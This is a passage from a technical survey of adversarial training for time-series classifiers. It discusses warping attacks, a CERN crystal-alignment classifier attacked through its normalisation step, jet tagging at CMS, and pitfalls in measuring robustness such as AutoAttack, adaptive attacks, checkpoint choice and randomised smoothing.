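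Lee, Kwon and Jo (2024) make time warping differentiable in *TADA* so that they can use gradients to search for harmful warps. Their goal is accuracy on data from new sources, such as a different hospital, rather than resistance to an attacker. They argue that ordinary adversarial augmentation prepares a network for changes in amplitude but not in timing.

Virtual adversarial training looks for the small perturbation that most changes a network's prediction, then trains the network to keep its prediction stable under that perturbation. Like the second term of TRADES, it needs no labels, so it can be used on unlabelled series. Pan and Li (2025), in *Functional Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Time Series Classification*, argue that it often works poorly on time series because the perturbations ignore the order of the readings.

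### Resistance to other perturbations

A network that resists one kind of perturbation may still be vulnerable to another. Belkhouja and colleagues also used DTW-AR examples to attack an LSTM, which reads a series step by step, and a transformer. The table shows how often each network predicted the attacker's target class.

| Dataset | LSTM, normal training | LSTM, PGD training | Transformer, normal training | Transformer, PGD training |
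|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 97% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Epilepsy | 89% | 75% | 85% | 65% |
| ERing | 98% | 91% | 73% | 69% |
| Heartbeat | 65% | 55% | 91% | 85% |
| RacketSports | 91% | 85% | 73% | 66% |

PGD training reduced the warping attack's success rate by about 8 points on average and never by more than 20, so most of the training's protection does not carry over to warping. The attacks came from a separate convolutional network, so an attacker with access to the LSTM or transformer would probably succeed more often.

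Protection against one kind of perturbation sometimes makes another more harmful. This happened with smoothed attacks on the ECG networks that Ma and Liang trained at larger perturbation budgets.

Training on warped examples doesn't automatically protect against ordinary perturbations either. Although the DTW set contains the Euclidean one, DTW-AR samples only part of the DTW set, and its second term steers the samples away from the Euclidean part. Belkhouja and colleagues found that networks did worst when every training example used that term and best when only some did, which suggests that the two kinds of perturbation complement each other.

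This makes it hard to tell whether a smaller loss of clean accuracy comes from a better kind of perturbation or a weaker one. In Ma and Liang's experiments, small L∞ perturbations also raised clean accuracy, by slightly more than DTW-AR did on average. Higher clean accuracy is therefore not evidence that DTW or statistical features describe the classes better than the L∞ norm does.

A fair comparison would first adjust each kind of perturbation until the same normally trained network misclassified equally many perturbed test series, for example half of them. It would then train a separate copy of the network on each kind and test every copy against new attacks of all kinds, computed using that copy's weights. If training on warping still reduced clean accuracy less for the same average robustness, the choice of perturbation would be the likely reason. None of the published experiments matches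 the attacks in this way.

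## A classifier in use at CERN

DTW and statistical features are general attempts to describe which changes leave a time series in the same class. Fink and colleagues instead based their attacker's budget on the noise in one instrument. Their classifier helps operators align equipment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator. Because the classifier is part of a working system, they also had to consider how each recording is normalised. Many experiments avoid this step by attacking series that are already normalised.

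### Beam-loss signals

Particles that stray from the centre of the LHC's beam form a halo around it, which can damage the machine or heat a magnet until it stops superconducting. Bent crystals a few millimetres long remove the halo by steering it into an absorber. Ricci, D'Andrea and colleagues (2024) introduced the classifier in *Machine learning based crystal collimator alignment optimization*, where they compare the crystal's effect to that of a magnetic field of hundreds of tesla. Particles follow the bend, an effect known as channeling, only if they enter almost parallel to the crystal's atomic planes. In *Prospects to Apply Machine Learning to Optimize the Operation*, D'Andrea, Azzopardi and colleagues put the limit at 2.5 microradians, or a quarter of a millimetre over 100 metres.

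Operators find the right angle by slowly rotating the crystal while two monitors, one near the crystal and one at the absorber, record particle losses. When channeling starts, losses typically fall at the crystal and rise sharply at the absorber. The recordings form a two-channel time series. A small convolutional network classifies the most recent window of readings as channeling, no channeling, or "partial well", a shallower effect that operators do not want. The window moves forward one reading at a time, and operators look for the region where the probability of channeling is high.

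Experts labelled 1,689 windows from hundreds of scans, and Fink and colleagues used 296 of them for testing. CERN's *Machine Learning model classifying crystal channeling in operation in CCC* describes an earlier dataset of 1,332 signals recorded at one reading per second. After a successful test with lead-ion beams, CERN decided to add the network to the software that operators use.

The length of a window depends on the crystal and the rotation speed. The program z-normalises each channel of the window separately, then adds zeros at the start until the window has 630 readings.

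### Noise shared by two monitors

Electronic noise affects each monitor separately, while fluctuations in the beam affect both at once. The threat model therefore has two parts. At time $t$, the perturbation of channel $c$ is

$$\delta_{t,c} = \sigma_c \,\big(0.10\, u_t + 0.02\, v_{t,c}\big), \qquad -1 \le u_t,\, v_{t,c} \le 1,$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the channel's standard deviation within the window, $u_t$ is the noise that both channels share, and $v_{t,c}$ is the noise in that channel alone. Fink and colleagues chose 0.10 and 0.02 as a cautious upper bound on the noise in normal recordings.

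Under the shared-noise model, each channel can move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the two movements can differ by at most 0.04. An attacker can raise both channels by 0.12 but cannot raise one and lower the other by that amount, which an L∞ budget of 0.12 would allow. At any time point, the paired movements allowed by the shared-noise model cover about 31% of the area allowed by the L∞ budget. The model mostly excludes opposite movements, which most resemble the start of channeling, so it should reduce the risk that a perturbation changes the true class.

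This test is useful even if nobody is tampering with the monitors. But random noise is rarely as harmful as an adversarial perturbation, so robust accuracy will usually be lower than accuracy under ordinary noise.

### Inputs that no recording could produce

Standard attack software normally alters the numbers that enter the network, which here are the normalised readings rather than the recorded ones. For example, the three-reading window (1, 2, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.816, so normalisation changes it to (−1.225, 0, 1.225).

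| Perturbation, in standard deviations | Added after normalisation | Added to the recording, then normalised |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1.225, 0, 1.225) | (−1.225, 0, 1.225) |
| First reading raised by 0.1 | (−1.125, 0, 1.225) | (−1.207, −0.035, 1.242) |
| All readings raised by 0.1 | (−1.125, 0.1, 1.325) | (−1.225, 0, 1.225) |

The altered series in the middle column have means of 0.033 and 0.1, but normalisation always gives a mean of 0, so no recording could produce them. In the right-hand column, raising the first reading has less than a fifth of the intended effect on that reading, and raising all three has no effect. Fink and colleagues prove that for every window whose readings vary, there are some perturbations of the normalised input that no recording could produce, however small the budget.

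Normalisation fixes only the mean and standard deviation of each channel. The network was never trained on a window with a different mean, and it averages its internal features over time, so a small shift in the same direction at each of the hundreds of readings in a window could add up to a large effect. The padding also allows attacks that could not occur in practice, because the software can change zeros that do not come from the monitors.

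### Attacking through the preprocessing

Correcting an impossible input afterwards may undo the attack, so the search itself has to take account of the preprocessing. Fink and colleagues put an extra layer, or wrapper, in front of the network. The attack software controls only the noise variables $u$ and $v$. The wrapper adds the resulting noise to the recording $x$ and repeats the preprocessing:

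$$\hat x = x + \delta(u, v), \qquad \hat z = m \cdot \frac{\hat x - \mu(\hat x)}{\sigma(\hat x)} .$$

The mask $m$ is 0 at padded positions and 1 elsewhere. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are computed separately for each channel from the altered recording. Standard software can then run PGD with a budget of 1 on $u$ and $v$, and the threat model allows every perturbation it tries.

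The wrapper also gives the attack the correct gradient. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a normalised reading, and let a bar denote an average over the unpadded part of a channel. The gradient with respect to the recording is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat x_t} = \frac{1}{\sigma(\hat x)} \Big( g_t - \bar g - \hat z_t\, \overline{g \hat z} \Big).$$

Subtracting $\bar g$ removes the part of the gradient that would only shift the whole channel, and the last term removes the part that would only stretch it.

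Suppose that the loss in the three-reading example rises only with the first normalised reading, so that $g = (1, 0, 0)$. The expression in brackets is then (0.17, −0.33, 0.17), so the attacker raises the first and third readings of the recording and lowers the second. Moving each by a tenth of a standard deviation raises the first normalised reading by 0.072. An attack that ignored normalisation would raise only the first reading of the recording, which would raise the first normalised reading by 0.018.

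*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) likewise argues that, for sound classifiers, testing the whole pipeline is more realistic than testing the model alone. The wrapper does not make robustness provable, however, because formal verification tools have difficulty with the variance, square root and division in the normalisation step. The results below therefore come from attacks and are upper estimates of robustness.

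### Tool-reported and pipeline-checked accuracy

Fink and colleagues ran PGD with two standard software packages, Foolbox and ART. They first recorded the robust accuracy that the software reported. They then passed each successful example through the real pipeline and counted it only if it stayed within the limits and still changed the prediction. (Their robust accuracy is the share of unchanged predictions, including wrong ones.)

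| Attack | Software | Tool-reported | Pipeline-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wrapper | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Full wrapper | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Mean and standard deviation fixed at their original values | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Padding can change | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| Normalised input, no corrections | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |
| Normalised input, masked and normalised again | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |

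The software reported that the naive attack, which altered the normalised input without corrections, succeeded on 268 of the 296 windows, but only 69 of those successes passed the check. Anyone relying on the software's figure would have concluded that the classifier had almost no robustness to ordinary sensor noise.

Checking the results afterwards doesn't fully correct for a badly designed attack. When ART could change the padding, it reported success on 84 windows, but only 24 of those passed the check. With the full wrapper, it found valid examples for 48 windows. The attack that could change the padding had concentrated on changes that the pipeline would discard, and it missed many that would have worked. The robust accuracy ART reported for that attack was therefore too low, and the figure after the pipeline check was too high.

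The naive attack's checked figure of 76.7% is close to the full wrapper's 79.4%, but the two attacks searched different sets of perturbations. Both attacks on the normalised input could change each channel independently by 0.12. For the version that normalises again, this is equivalent to adding independent noise of that size to the recording, so its 66.9% mainly reflects the effect of no longer assuming shared noise. Dropping that assumption made another 37 windows vulnerable.

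The check may not have enforced the shared-noise assumption. Fink and colleagues define a valid example as one that satisfies the full threat model, but they describe the check as covering only the padding and the limits for each channel. If it also covered shared noise, then all 98 examples found by the attack that normalises again were valid under the full threat model, while the full wrapper found only 61. Robust accuracy could then be no higher than 66.9%, and 79.4% would be a substantial overestimate. More likely, many of the 98 examples change the two channels in ways that the shared-noise model excludes.

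With the same wrapper and settings, PGD succeeded on 13 more windows in the Foolbox software library than in ART. The lower robust accuracy, 79.4% with Foolbox, is the better estimate.

### Fine-tuning the network

Fink and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on PGD examples and tested both versions at the budget based on measured noise, at half that budget and at twice that budget.

| | Original | Fine-tuned | Change, in windows |
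|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.9% | 94.3% | +1 |
| Robust accuracy, half the measured budget | 87.2% | 91.9% | +14 |
| Robust accuracy, measured budget | 79.4% | 86.2% | +20 |
| Robust accuracy, twice the measured budget | 39.2% | 57.8% | +55 |

Robustness improved at every budget, with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. The researchers suggest that the attacked windows acted as extra training data, but a difference of one window in 296 is too small to establish an improvement or rule out a small loss. Han's average loss for InceptionTime on the UCR archive, 1.6 percentage points, would be about five windows here, too few to distinguish from chance.

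The gain in robustness does not depend on the unusual definition of robust accuracy. The original network misclassified 18 unaltered windows and the fine-tuned one 17. Depending on how many of those wrong predictions stayed the same under attack, the share of windows that were both correct and stable at the measured budget was between 73.3% and 79.4% for the original network and between 80.4% and 86.2% after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning raised the share in every case. However, the figures depend on PGD, so gradient masking remains possible.

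The loss of clean accuracy may have been small because the threat model mostly excludes movements that resemble a change of class, and because fine-tuning begins with a network that already classifies well. Fink and colleagues did not publish the figures behind their preference for fine-tuning over full adversarial training, so it is unclear how much the starting point helped. Fine-tuning another copy of the network for equally long on unaltered windows would separate the effect of the attacks from that of additional training. The experiment shows that one network on one dataset can become more robust without a large loss of clean accuracy, but not how often other sensor classifiers would do so.

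### Errors across neighbouring windows

Operators look at a whole curve of probabilities, so accuracy on separate windows doesn't fully describe the risk to them. They could probably ignore one wrong prediction among many correct ones. A run of errors is more serious because it might hide the correct angle and force them to repeat the scan, or make them stop at a poor angle.

Neighbouring windows share almost all their readings, so an attacker cannot perturb each one separately. Fink and colleagues therefore searched for a single perturbation of a scan that would cause errors in as many of windows 190 to 205 as possible. The perturbation steadily lowered the probability of channeling and changed predictions in that region to "partial well", while the rest of the curve looked much the same.

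This demonstration used one scan, so it gives no estimate of how common such runs are. They might be more common than separate tests suggest if neighbouring windows tend to be vulnerable to the same perturbation, or less common because one perturbation must work for all of them. Because attacks still succeeded after fine-tuning, the researchers consider fully automatic alignment a challenge. Human operators currently check the result and usually align the crystals with low-intensity beams, which limits the harm an error can do.

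### Other classifiers tested on real equipment

Few studies test adversarial training on working industrial equipment. *Cyber-Resilient Fault Diagnosis Methodology in Inverter-Based Resource-Dominated Microgrids with Single-Point Measurement* (2025), for example, trains a fault classifier for small power grids against PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but all 5,600 samples come from a simulation.

The closest industrial comparison is a study of a fan motor in a Greek fibre factory. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025) physically disturbed the motor in five ways, including moving a vibration sensor, loosening a bolt and attaching a small magnet to the fan's impeller. The motor's classifier used vibration, speed, temperature and current to recognise normal operation and three faults. It labelled 89.3% of the recordings made with the magnet attached as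 showing an unbalanced impeller. The researchers count this as an error, although the magnet did unbalance the impeller.

As a defence, the researchers kept the network's feature layers fixed and trained a new final classifier on labelled recordings of both faults and disturbances. The original network was 97.8% accurate, and the best new version was 96.5% accurate. The second test included the disturbances as additional labelled examples, so the 1.3-point difference does not measure a loss of clean accuracy. The new classifier learned to recognise five particular interventions on one motor, and this may not help it recognise a different intervention.

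Another group at CERN uses adversarial training on a much larger scale, though not for time series. The CMS experiment classifies jets, sprays of particles from collisions, by the type of particle that produced each one. Its classifiers learn from imperfect simulations of collisions. *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (Stein, Coubez and colleagues, 2022) proposes training on altered inputs so that a classifier relies less on details that the simulation gets wrong.

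Later tests used real collisions. *A modern framework for jet tagger development* (2023) compared normal training with training on FGSM examples for the same network design, using data that CMS recorded in 2017. Adversarial training brought the network's outputs on simulated and real collisions much closer together. For another CMS classifier, *HHH Whitepaper* (2024) reports better agreement "at a similar performance".

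CMS has since included adversarial training in UParT, a newer classifier. *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (Sarkar, 2026) describes UParT as the experiment's best-performing model for identifying jets from heavy quarks. UParT also differs in design from most of its predecessors, so its ranking doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

The jet results raise the possibility that, when training data differ from the data a classifier is used on, adversarial training could lower accuracy on test examples from the training source but raise it in practice. Tests on a single source of data would miss such a gain. Closer agreement between simulation and real collisions is consistent with a gain, but it does not show that the classifier identifies more real jets correctly.

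## How measurement choices change the trade-off

In published experiments on time series, adversarial training has lowered clean accuracy by as much as 17 percentage points and has sometimes raised it. Part of this range comes from real differences between datasets and networks. The rest comes from measurement choices: which attack researchers ran, which series they counted, and which network they used as the baseline.

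### The results side by side

The table below lists the main experiments that reported numerical losses in clean accuracy or gains in robustness. Both are in percentage points, and a negative loss means that clean accuracy rose. Where a study used several attacks, the table gives the gain under PGD or BIM, which most of the studies used.

| Experiment | Budget in standard deviations | Training | Test attack | Clean-accuracy cost | Robust gain | Points gained per point lost |
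|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroto and colleagues, radio signals | about 0.18 | Attacks at the test budget | Same budget | 12.8 | 19.4 | 1.5 |
| Chen, Wang and Wu, four-class EEG, EEGNet | 0.01 | FGSM | PGD | 4.1 | 13.1 | 3.2 |
| Character Trajectories | 0.3 | PGD | Five attacks | 2.8 | Curves only | Unknown |
| Han, InceptionTime, UCR archive | 0.1 | PGD and original series | PGD | 1.6 | 10.1 | 6.3 |
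| Ma and Liang, MIT-BIH, fully connected network | Unknown | Attacks at the test budget | PGD | 1.3 | 57.1 | 44 |
| Han, ResNet18, part of the UCR archive | 0.1 | PGD and original series | PGD | 0.7 | 14.8 | 21 |
| Chen, Wang and Wu, two-class EEG, ShallowCNN | 0.01 | FGSM | PGD | −0.2 | 20.3 | Undefined |
| Fink and colleagues, CERN | 0.12 | PGD fine-tuning | PGD through the preprocessing | −0.3 | 6.8 | Undefined |
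| Sarkar and colleagues, eight UCR datasets | 0.1 (up to 0.33 in training) | Slope-scaled gradient signs | BIM aimed at other networks | −1.1 | 33.9 | Undefined |
| Ma and Liang, CPSC2018, trained at 0.01 | Unknown | Attacked and original recordings | PGD | −3.1 | 63.2 | Undefined |
| Rathore and colleagues, 54 UCR datasets | 0.1 | FGSM computed once, fine-tuning | BIM | Not reported | 53.1 (between medians) | Unknown |

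The UCR budgets assume z-normalised series. Ma and Liang scaled the CPSC2018 recordings to lie between −1 and 1, so the same budget can equal a different number of standard deviations in each recording. The table leaves out training on warped series because a limit on warping can't be converted to standard deviations.

### Points gained per point lost

The ratios of robustness gained to clean accuracy lost in the last column cannot be compared between studies. Han's ratio is more than three times as high for ResNet18 (21) as for InceptionTime (6.3), but the difference may come from the datasets, because Han tested InceptionTime on the whole UCR archive and ResNet18 on only part of it. The ResNet18 ratio is also imprecise, because the loss of 0.7 points is the difference between two rounded accuracies. The true loss could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8 points, which puts the ratio between about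 18 and 25 before allowing for chance.

The choice of attack also changes the ratio for the same pair of networks. InceptionTime gained 12.4 points under BIM but only 4.6 under SWAP, an attack that tries to push the second-ranked class just above the first. The ratio is therefore 7.8 under BIM and 2.9 under SWAP.

The test budget can matter even more. Chen, Wang and Wu also trained EEGNet on the P300 dataset to recognise the brain's response to a target stimulus. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by 0.65 points. Under PGD, the networks trained with and without adversarial training give the following results.

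| Test budget | Normal training | Adversarial training | Gain | Points gained per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.29% | 58.51% | 0.22 | 0.3 |
| 0.03 | 50.80% | 54.18% | 3.38 | 5.2 |
| 0.05 | 43.95% | 49.80% | 5.85 | 9.0 |

At the smallest budget, adversarial training costs more than it gains. At the largest, it gains nine points for each one lost.

The ratio of robust accuracy gained to clean accuracy lost is not meaningful when clean accuracy rises. On the two-class EEG data, ShallowCNN's clean accuracy rose by 0.17 points after training on FGSM examples and by 0.02 points after training on PGD examples. Dividing the robust gains by these negative losses gives −119 and −986, although the two networks perform almost identically.

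A more useful summary is the one calculated earlier for several studies, the share of attacked series at which the two networks make equally many mistakes. If $c$ is the clean-accuracy cost and $g$ the robust gain, both positive, this share is

$$p = \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

If adversarial training raises accuracy under attack without lowering clean accuracy, the robust network is at least as good whatever share of inputs is attacked. The formula still depends on the attack and the perturbation budget, so it can help someone who has chosen both, but it can't be used to rank studies that used different attacks or budgets.

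### Which series and datasets count

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified input. This choice can reverse the ranking of models by robustness. Chen, Wang and Wu trained EEGNet on aligned trials at several perturbation budgets and tested each version under PGD with a budget of 0.01.

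| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack, of all trials | Correct under attack, of those first correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73.3% | 66.8% | 91.2% |
| 0.05 | 67.5% | 64.8% | 96.0% |

(The last column assumes that the attack never corrects a mistake.)

The network trained at 0.01 is more robust when all trials are counted, but the network trained at 0.05 is more robust when only the trials that each network initially classified correctly are counted. The second measure hides the 0.05 network's lower clean accuracy because it excludes trials that the network already gets wrong. Counting all trials is therefore better for studying the trade-off.

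Researchers who run several attacks can report a separate accuracy for each or count a series as robust only if every attack fails on it. The second, combined figure is the relevant one because an attacker can choose whichever perturbation works. When Fink and colleagues attacked CERN's original classifier with two software packages, one changed the predictions for 61 of 296 windows and the other for 48. The combined robust accuracy would be 79.4% if the 48 windows were all among the 61, and 63.2% if none were.

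Averages over datasets can also mislead. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained InceptionTime on six UCR datasets with random noise added to the series. Increasing the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.4 changed accuracy as follows.

| Dataset | Test series | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
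| ChlorineConcentration | 3,840 | 82.1% | 59.5% | −22.6 |
| SyntheticControl | 300 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0 |
| CBF | 900 | 99.9% | 100.0% | +0.1 |
| CricketX | 390 | 82.3% | 83.1% | +0.8 |
| CricketY | 390 | 82.6% | 83.6% | +1.0 |
| CricketZ | 390 | 83.1% | 83.1% | 0 |

The average accuracy loss is 3.5 points when datasets are weighted equally and 13.8 points when series are weighted equally, but only one of the six datasets lost accuracy. Someone with a new dataset would learn more from the change in accuracy on each dataset than from either average.

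Unequal class sizes cause a similar problem. In the P300 dataset, each person has 3,300 trials, of which 557 are targets. A classifier that always answers "not a target" has a plain accuracy of 83.1% but a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, of 50%. If a normally trained network recognised 400 targets and 2,200 non-targets, and an adversarially trained one recognised 300 and 2,400, adversarial training would raise plain accuracy from 78.8% to 81.8% but lower balanced accuracy from 76.0% to 70.7%. Chen, Wang and Wu report balanced accuracy for this reason.

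### The baseline

A poor baseline hides the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. On DiatomSizeReduction, adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 62 points over the overfitted original network, but lowered it by about 4 points compared with the same network design trained on synthetic series. Both figures assume that the fine-tuned network was about as accurate on unaltered series as under FGSM.

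Unequal tuning can favor one method even when neither baseline is obviously bad. Suppose two methods are equally accurate on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. If a researcher tries ten settings of one method and one of the other, the best of the ten will on average look 1.5 points better by luck. Many of the losses in clean accuracy in the first table are no larger than this.

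### AutoAttack

PGD can fail if the step size or the loss suits the network badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to reduce this risk. It runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual cross-entropy loss;
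- the same attack with a different loss, aimed at each of several wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients.

The self-adjusting version of PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set iterations, it checks whether at least three quarters of its recent steps raised the loss. If not, it halves the step size and continues from the best perturbation found so far.

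The second loss addresses a weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose a network gives three classes the raw scores 4, 2 and 1. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no prediction, but the probabilities of the two wrong classes become so small that a computer working in single precision rounds them to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein instead use the difference of logits ratio,

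$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the true class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, it is $-(4-2)/(4-1) = -0.67$ both before and after the multiplication.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 image networks without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Such differences can change which network offers the better trade-off. A CIFAR-10 defence by Zhang and Xu had a clean accuracy of 90.3% and a reported robust accuracy of 68.7%, so it appeared to beat the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues on both measures (87.1% and 47.0%). Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 36.5%, compared with 44.0%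 for the older network.

AutoAttack must be modified to test many time-series classifiers. Its DLR loss requires at least three classes, and the targeted version requires four, so ItalyPowerDemand, with two classes, can use neither, and CERN's classifier, with three, can't use the targeted version. For such tasks, the attacker can use the difference between the scores of a wrong class and the true class instead. The attack must also allow negative values, because a normalised series, unlike an image, is not confined to the range from 0 to 1.

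Chen, Wang and Wu are among the few to have used AutoAttack on time series. On their four-class EEG data at a budget of 0.01, it lowered the adversarially trained EEGNet's accuracy to 48.9%, compared with 49.0% under PGD. It lowered the normally trained network's accuracy by only 0.3 points more than PGD did. A poor choice of step size or loss in PGD is therefore unlikely to explain the 13-point gain in robust accuracy.

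Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, since stronger attacks may exist. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public ranking of image defences, lists the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack result.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of how a particular defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them, although almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Their successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. They conclude that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have been enough for every defence.

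One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which values are kept, so the gradient is a poor predictor of the effect of a larger change. In Croce and Hein's tests of this defence, the four attacks in AutoAttack gave very different estimates of robust accuracy.

| Test of k-Winners-Take-All | Accuracy |
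|---|---|
| No attack | 79.3% |
| Reported by the original paper under attack | 52.4% |
| FAB | 79.3% |
| Self-adjusting PGD, cross-entropy | 40.0% |
| Self-adjusting PGD, DLR | 32.3% |
| Square Attack | 20.4% |
| All four combined | 18.5% |

FAB had no effect at all, while the attack without gradients did most of the damage.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defence, including any preprocessing, as Fink and colleagues did with their wrapper. If one component has no useful gradient, the attacker can run the real component in the forward pass and use a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. This might work against CASLCNet, the ECG network whose final layers depend on one largest difference at a time. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when they ran AutoAttack on nine defences with random components. Seven of the nine had robust accuracy more than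 10 points lower than reported.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that added a component to adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added component weakens the attack used in training, the network doesn't learn to resist stronger attacks.

Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidelines, which include a checklist of common errors, to prevent such mistakes. They warn that running even the best available attacks with default settings is not enough. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that researchers have mostly neglected the guidelines because they are hard to apply, and proposes automatic tests that detect when an attack has failed for technical reasons.

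Readers can check for several warning signs themselves, because a good attack should never do worse than a more limited one:

- **Accuracy rises with the budget.** Rathore and colleagues saw accuracy on the Car dataset rise slightly or level off at large budgets and suggest that heavily distorted series receive random predictions. A rise may also mean that the steps were too coarse, since their BIM steps were half the budget.
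- **One step does more damage than many.** This suggests gradient masking or an attack aimed at the wrong network.
- **A general perturbation beats a tailored one.** On the Trace dataset, BIM reduced a normally trained network's accuracy to 52%. A single perturbation added to every series reduced it to 34%, so BIM had missed successful perturbations for at least 18% of the series.
- **Accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy.** Label leaking is one possible cause.

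None of these signs proves that a network lacks robustness, and their absence does not prove that the attack was strong.

### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training. In robust overfitting, a network keeps improving on attacked training examples while its accuracy on attacked test examples falls. Clean test accuracy may still be rising, so someone who monitors only that won't notice the problem.

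The choice of checkpoint then determines the apparent cost. Suppose that a normally trained network has 90% clean and 5% robust accuracy, and that adversarial training gives these results:

| Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Cost | Gain | Points gained per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 epochs | 84% | 55% | 6 | 50 | 8.3 |
| After 200 epochs | 86% | 47% | 4 | 42 | 10.5 |

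The later network has lost 8 points of robustness, yet the ratio makes it look like the better bargain.

Long training on small datasets increases the risk of overfitting. Han trained for 1,000 epochs. Rathore and colleagues fine-tuned for 1,500 and lowered the learning rate based on the training loss, which cannot show whether robustness on new series has begun to fall. Both studies might therefore understate the robustness reached earlier in training, but neither reports accuracy at intermediate checkpoints.

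Stopping early avoids this problem, but using the test series to decide when to stop can inflate the reported accuracy. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 60%. On a test set of 200 series, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 measured accuracies would be 66.5% on average. Checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller. It would be about 3 points if their errors had a correlation of 0.8. Choosing the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy on the test set inflates clean accuracy in the same way, which makes the loss of clean accuracy look smaller.

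The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on separate validation series, using both attacked and unaltered versions. UCR datasets have only a training set and a test set, so the validation series must come from the training set. When a training set has only 16 series, this is hardly possible, and fixing the number of epochs in advance is safer.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within a certain distance can change a prediction. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests, a certificate guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between those two figures.

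Such proofs are difficult for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids the difficulty by certifying a new classifier built from the original one, $f$. The new classifier adds random noise to a series many times, lets $f$ classify every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; P\big(f(x + \xi) = k\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose that $f$ has a flat decision boundary at distance $R$ from $x$. The noise stays on the correct side with probability $p = \Phi(R/\sigma)$. Conversely, if the most common answer has a probability $p$ above one half, the boundary is at a distance of

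$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so no perturbation with an L2 norm below $R$ can change $g$'s output. With $\sigma = 0.4$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius $R$ is 0.93. A program can only estimate $p$ from a limited number of noisy copies, so it uses a cautious lower estimate, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

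An L2 radius is hard to compare with the usual L∞ budget. For a ChlorineConcentration series, which has 166 readings, an L2 radius of 0.93 guarantees an L∞ budget of only $0.93/\sqrt{166} \approx 0.07$. A longer series needs a larger L2 radius to guarantee the same L∞ budget.

Raising the noise level $\sigma$ makes a larger certified radius possible but also makes series harder to classify. Dong and colleagues tried to enlarge the radius without adding noise. They trained one network on noisy series with stretches totaling 10% of the readings set to zero. To make a prediction, they applied five fixed patterns of zeros to each noisy copy and averaged the network's outputs. Averaging makes the outputs less variable, so the leading class wins more consistently and $p$ rises. The table shows accuracy and average certified radius for InceptionTime.

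| Noise level | ChlorineConcentration, single network | ChlorineConcentration, self-ensemble | CricketX, single network | CricketX, self-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.1%, 0.144 | 81.0%, 0.146 | 82.3%, 0.230 | 84.4%, 0.232 |
| 0.4 | 59.5%, 0.243 | 60.4%, 0.540 | 83.1%, 0.814 | 81.5%, 0.874 |
| 1.6 | 54.8%, 3.228 | 54.5%, 3.752 | 78.5%, 2.078 | 74.4%, 2.182 |

On ChlorineConcentration at a noise level of 0.4, the self-ensemble more than doubled the radius without lowering accuracy. Training it took about a fifth as long as training five separate networks. The method worked less well with an LSTM-based network, which is more sensitive to missing readings.

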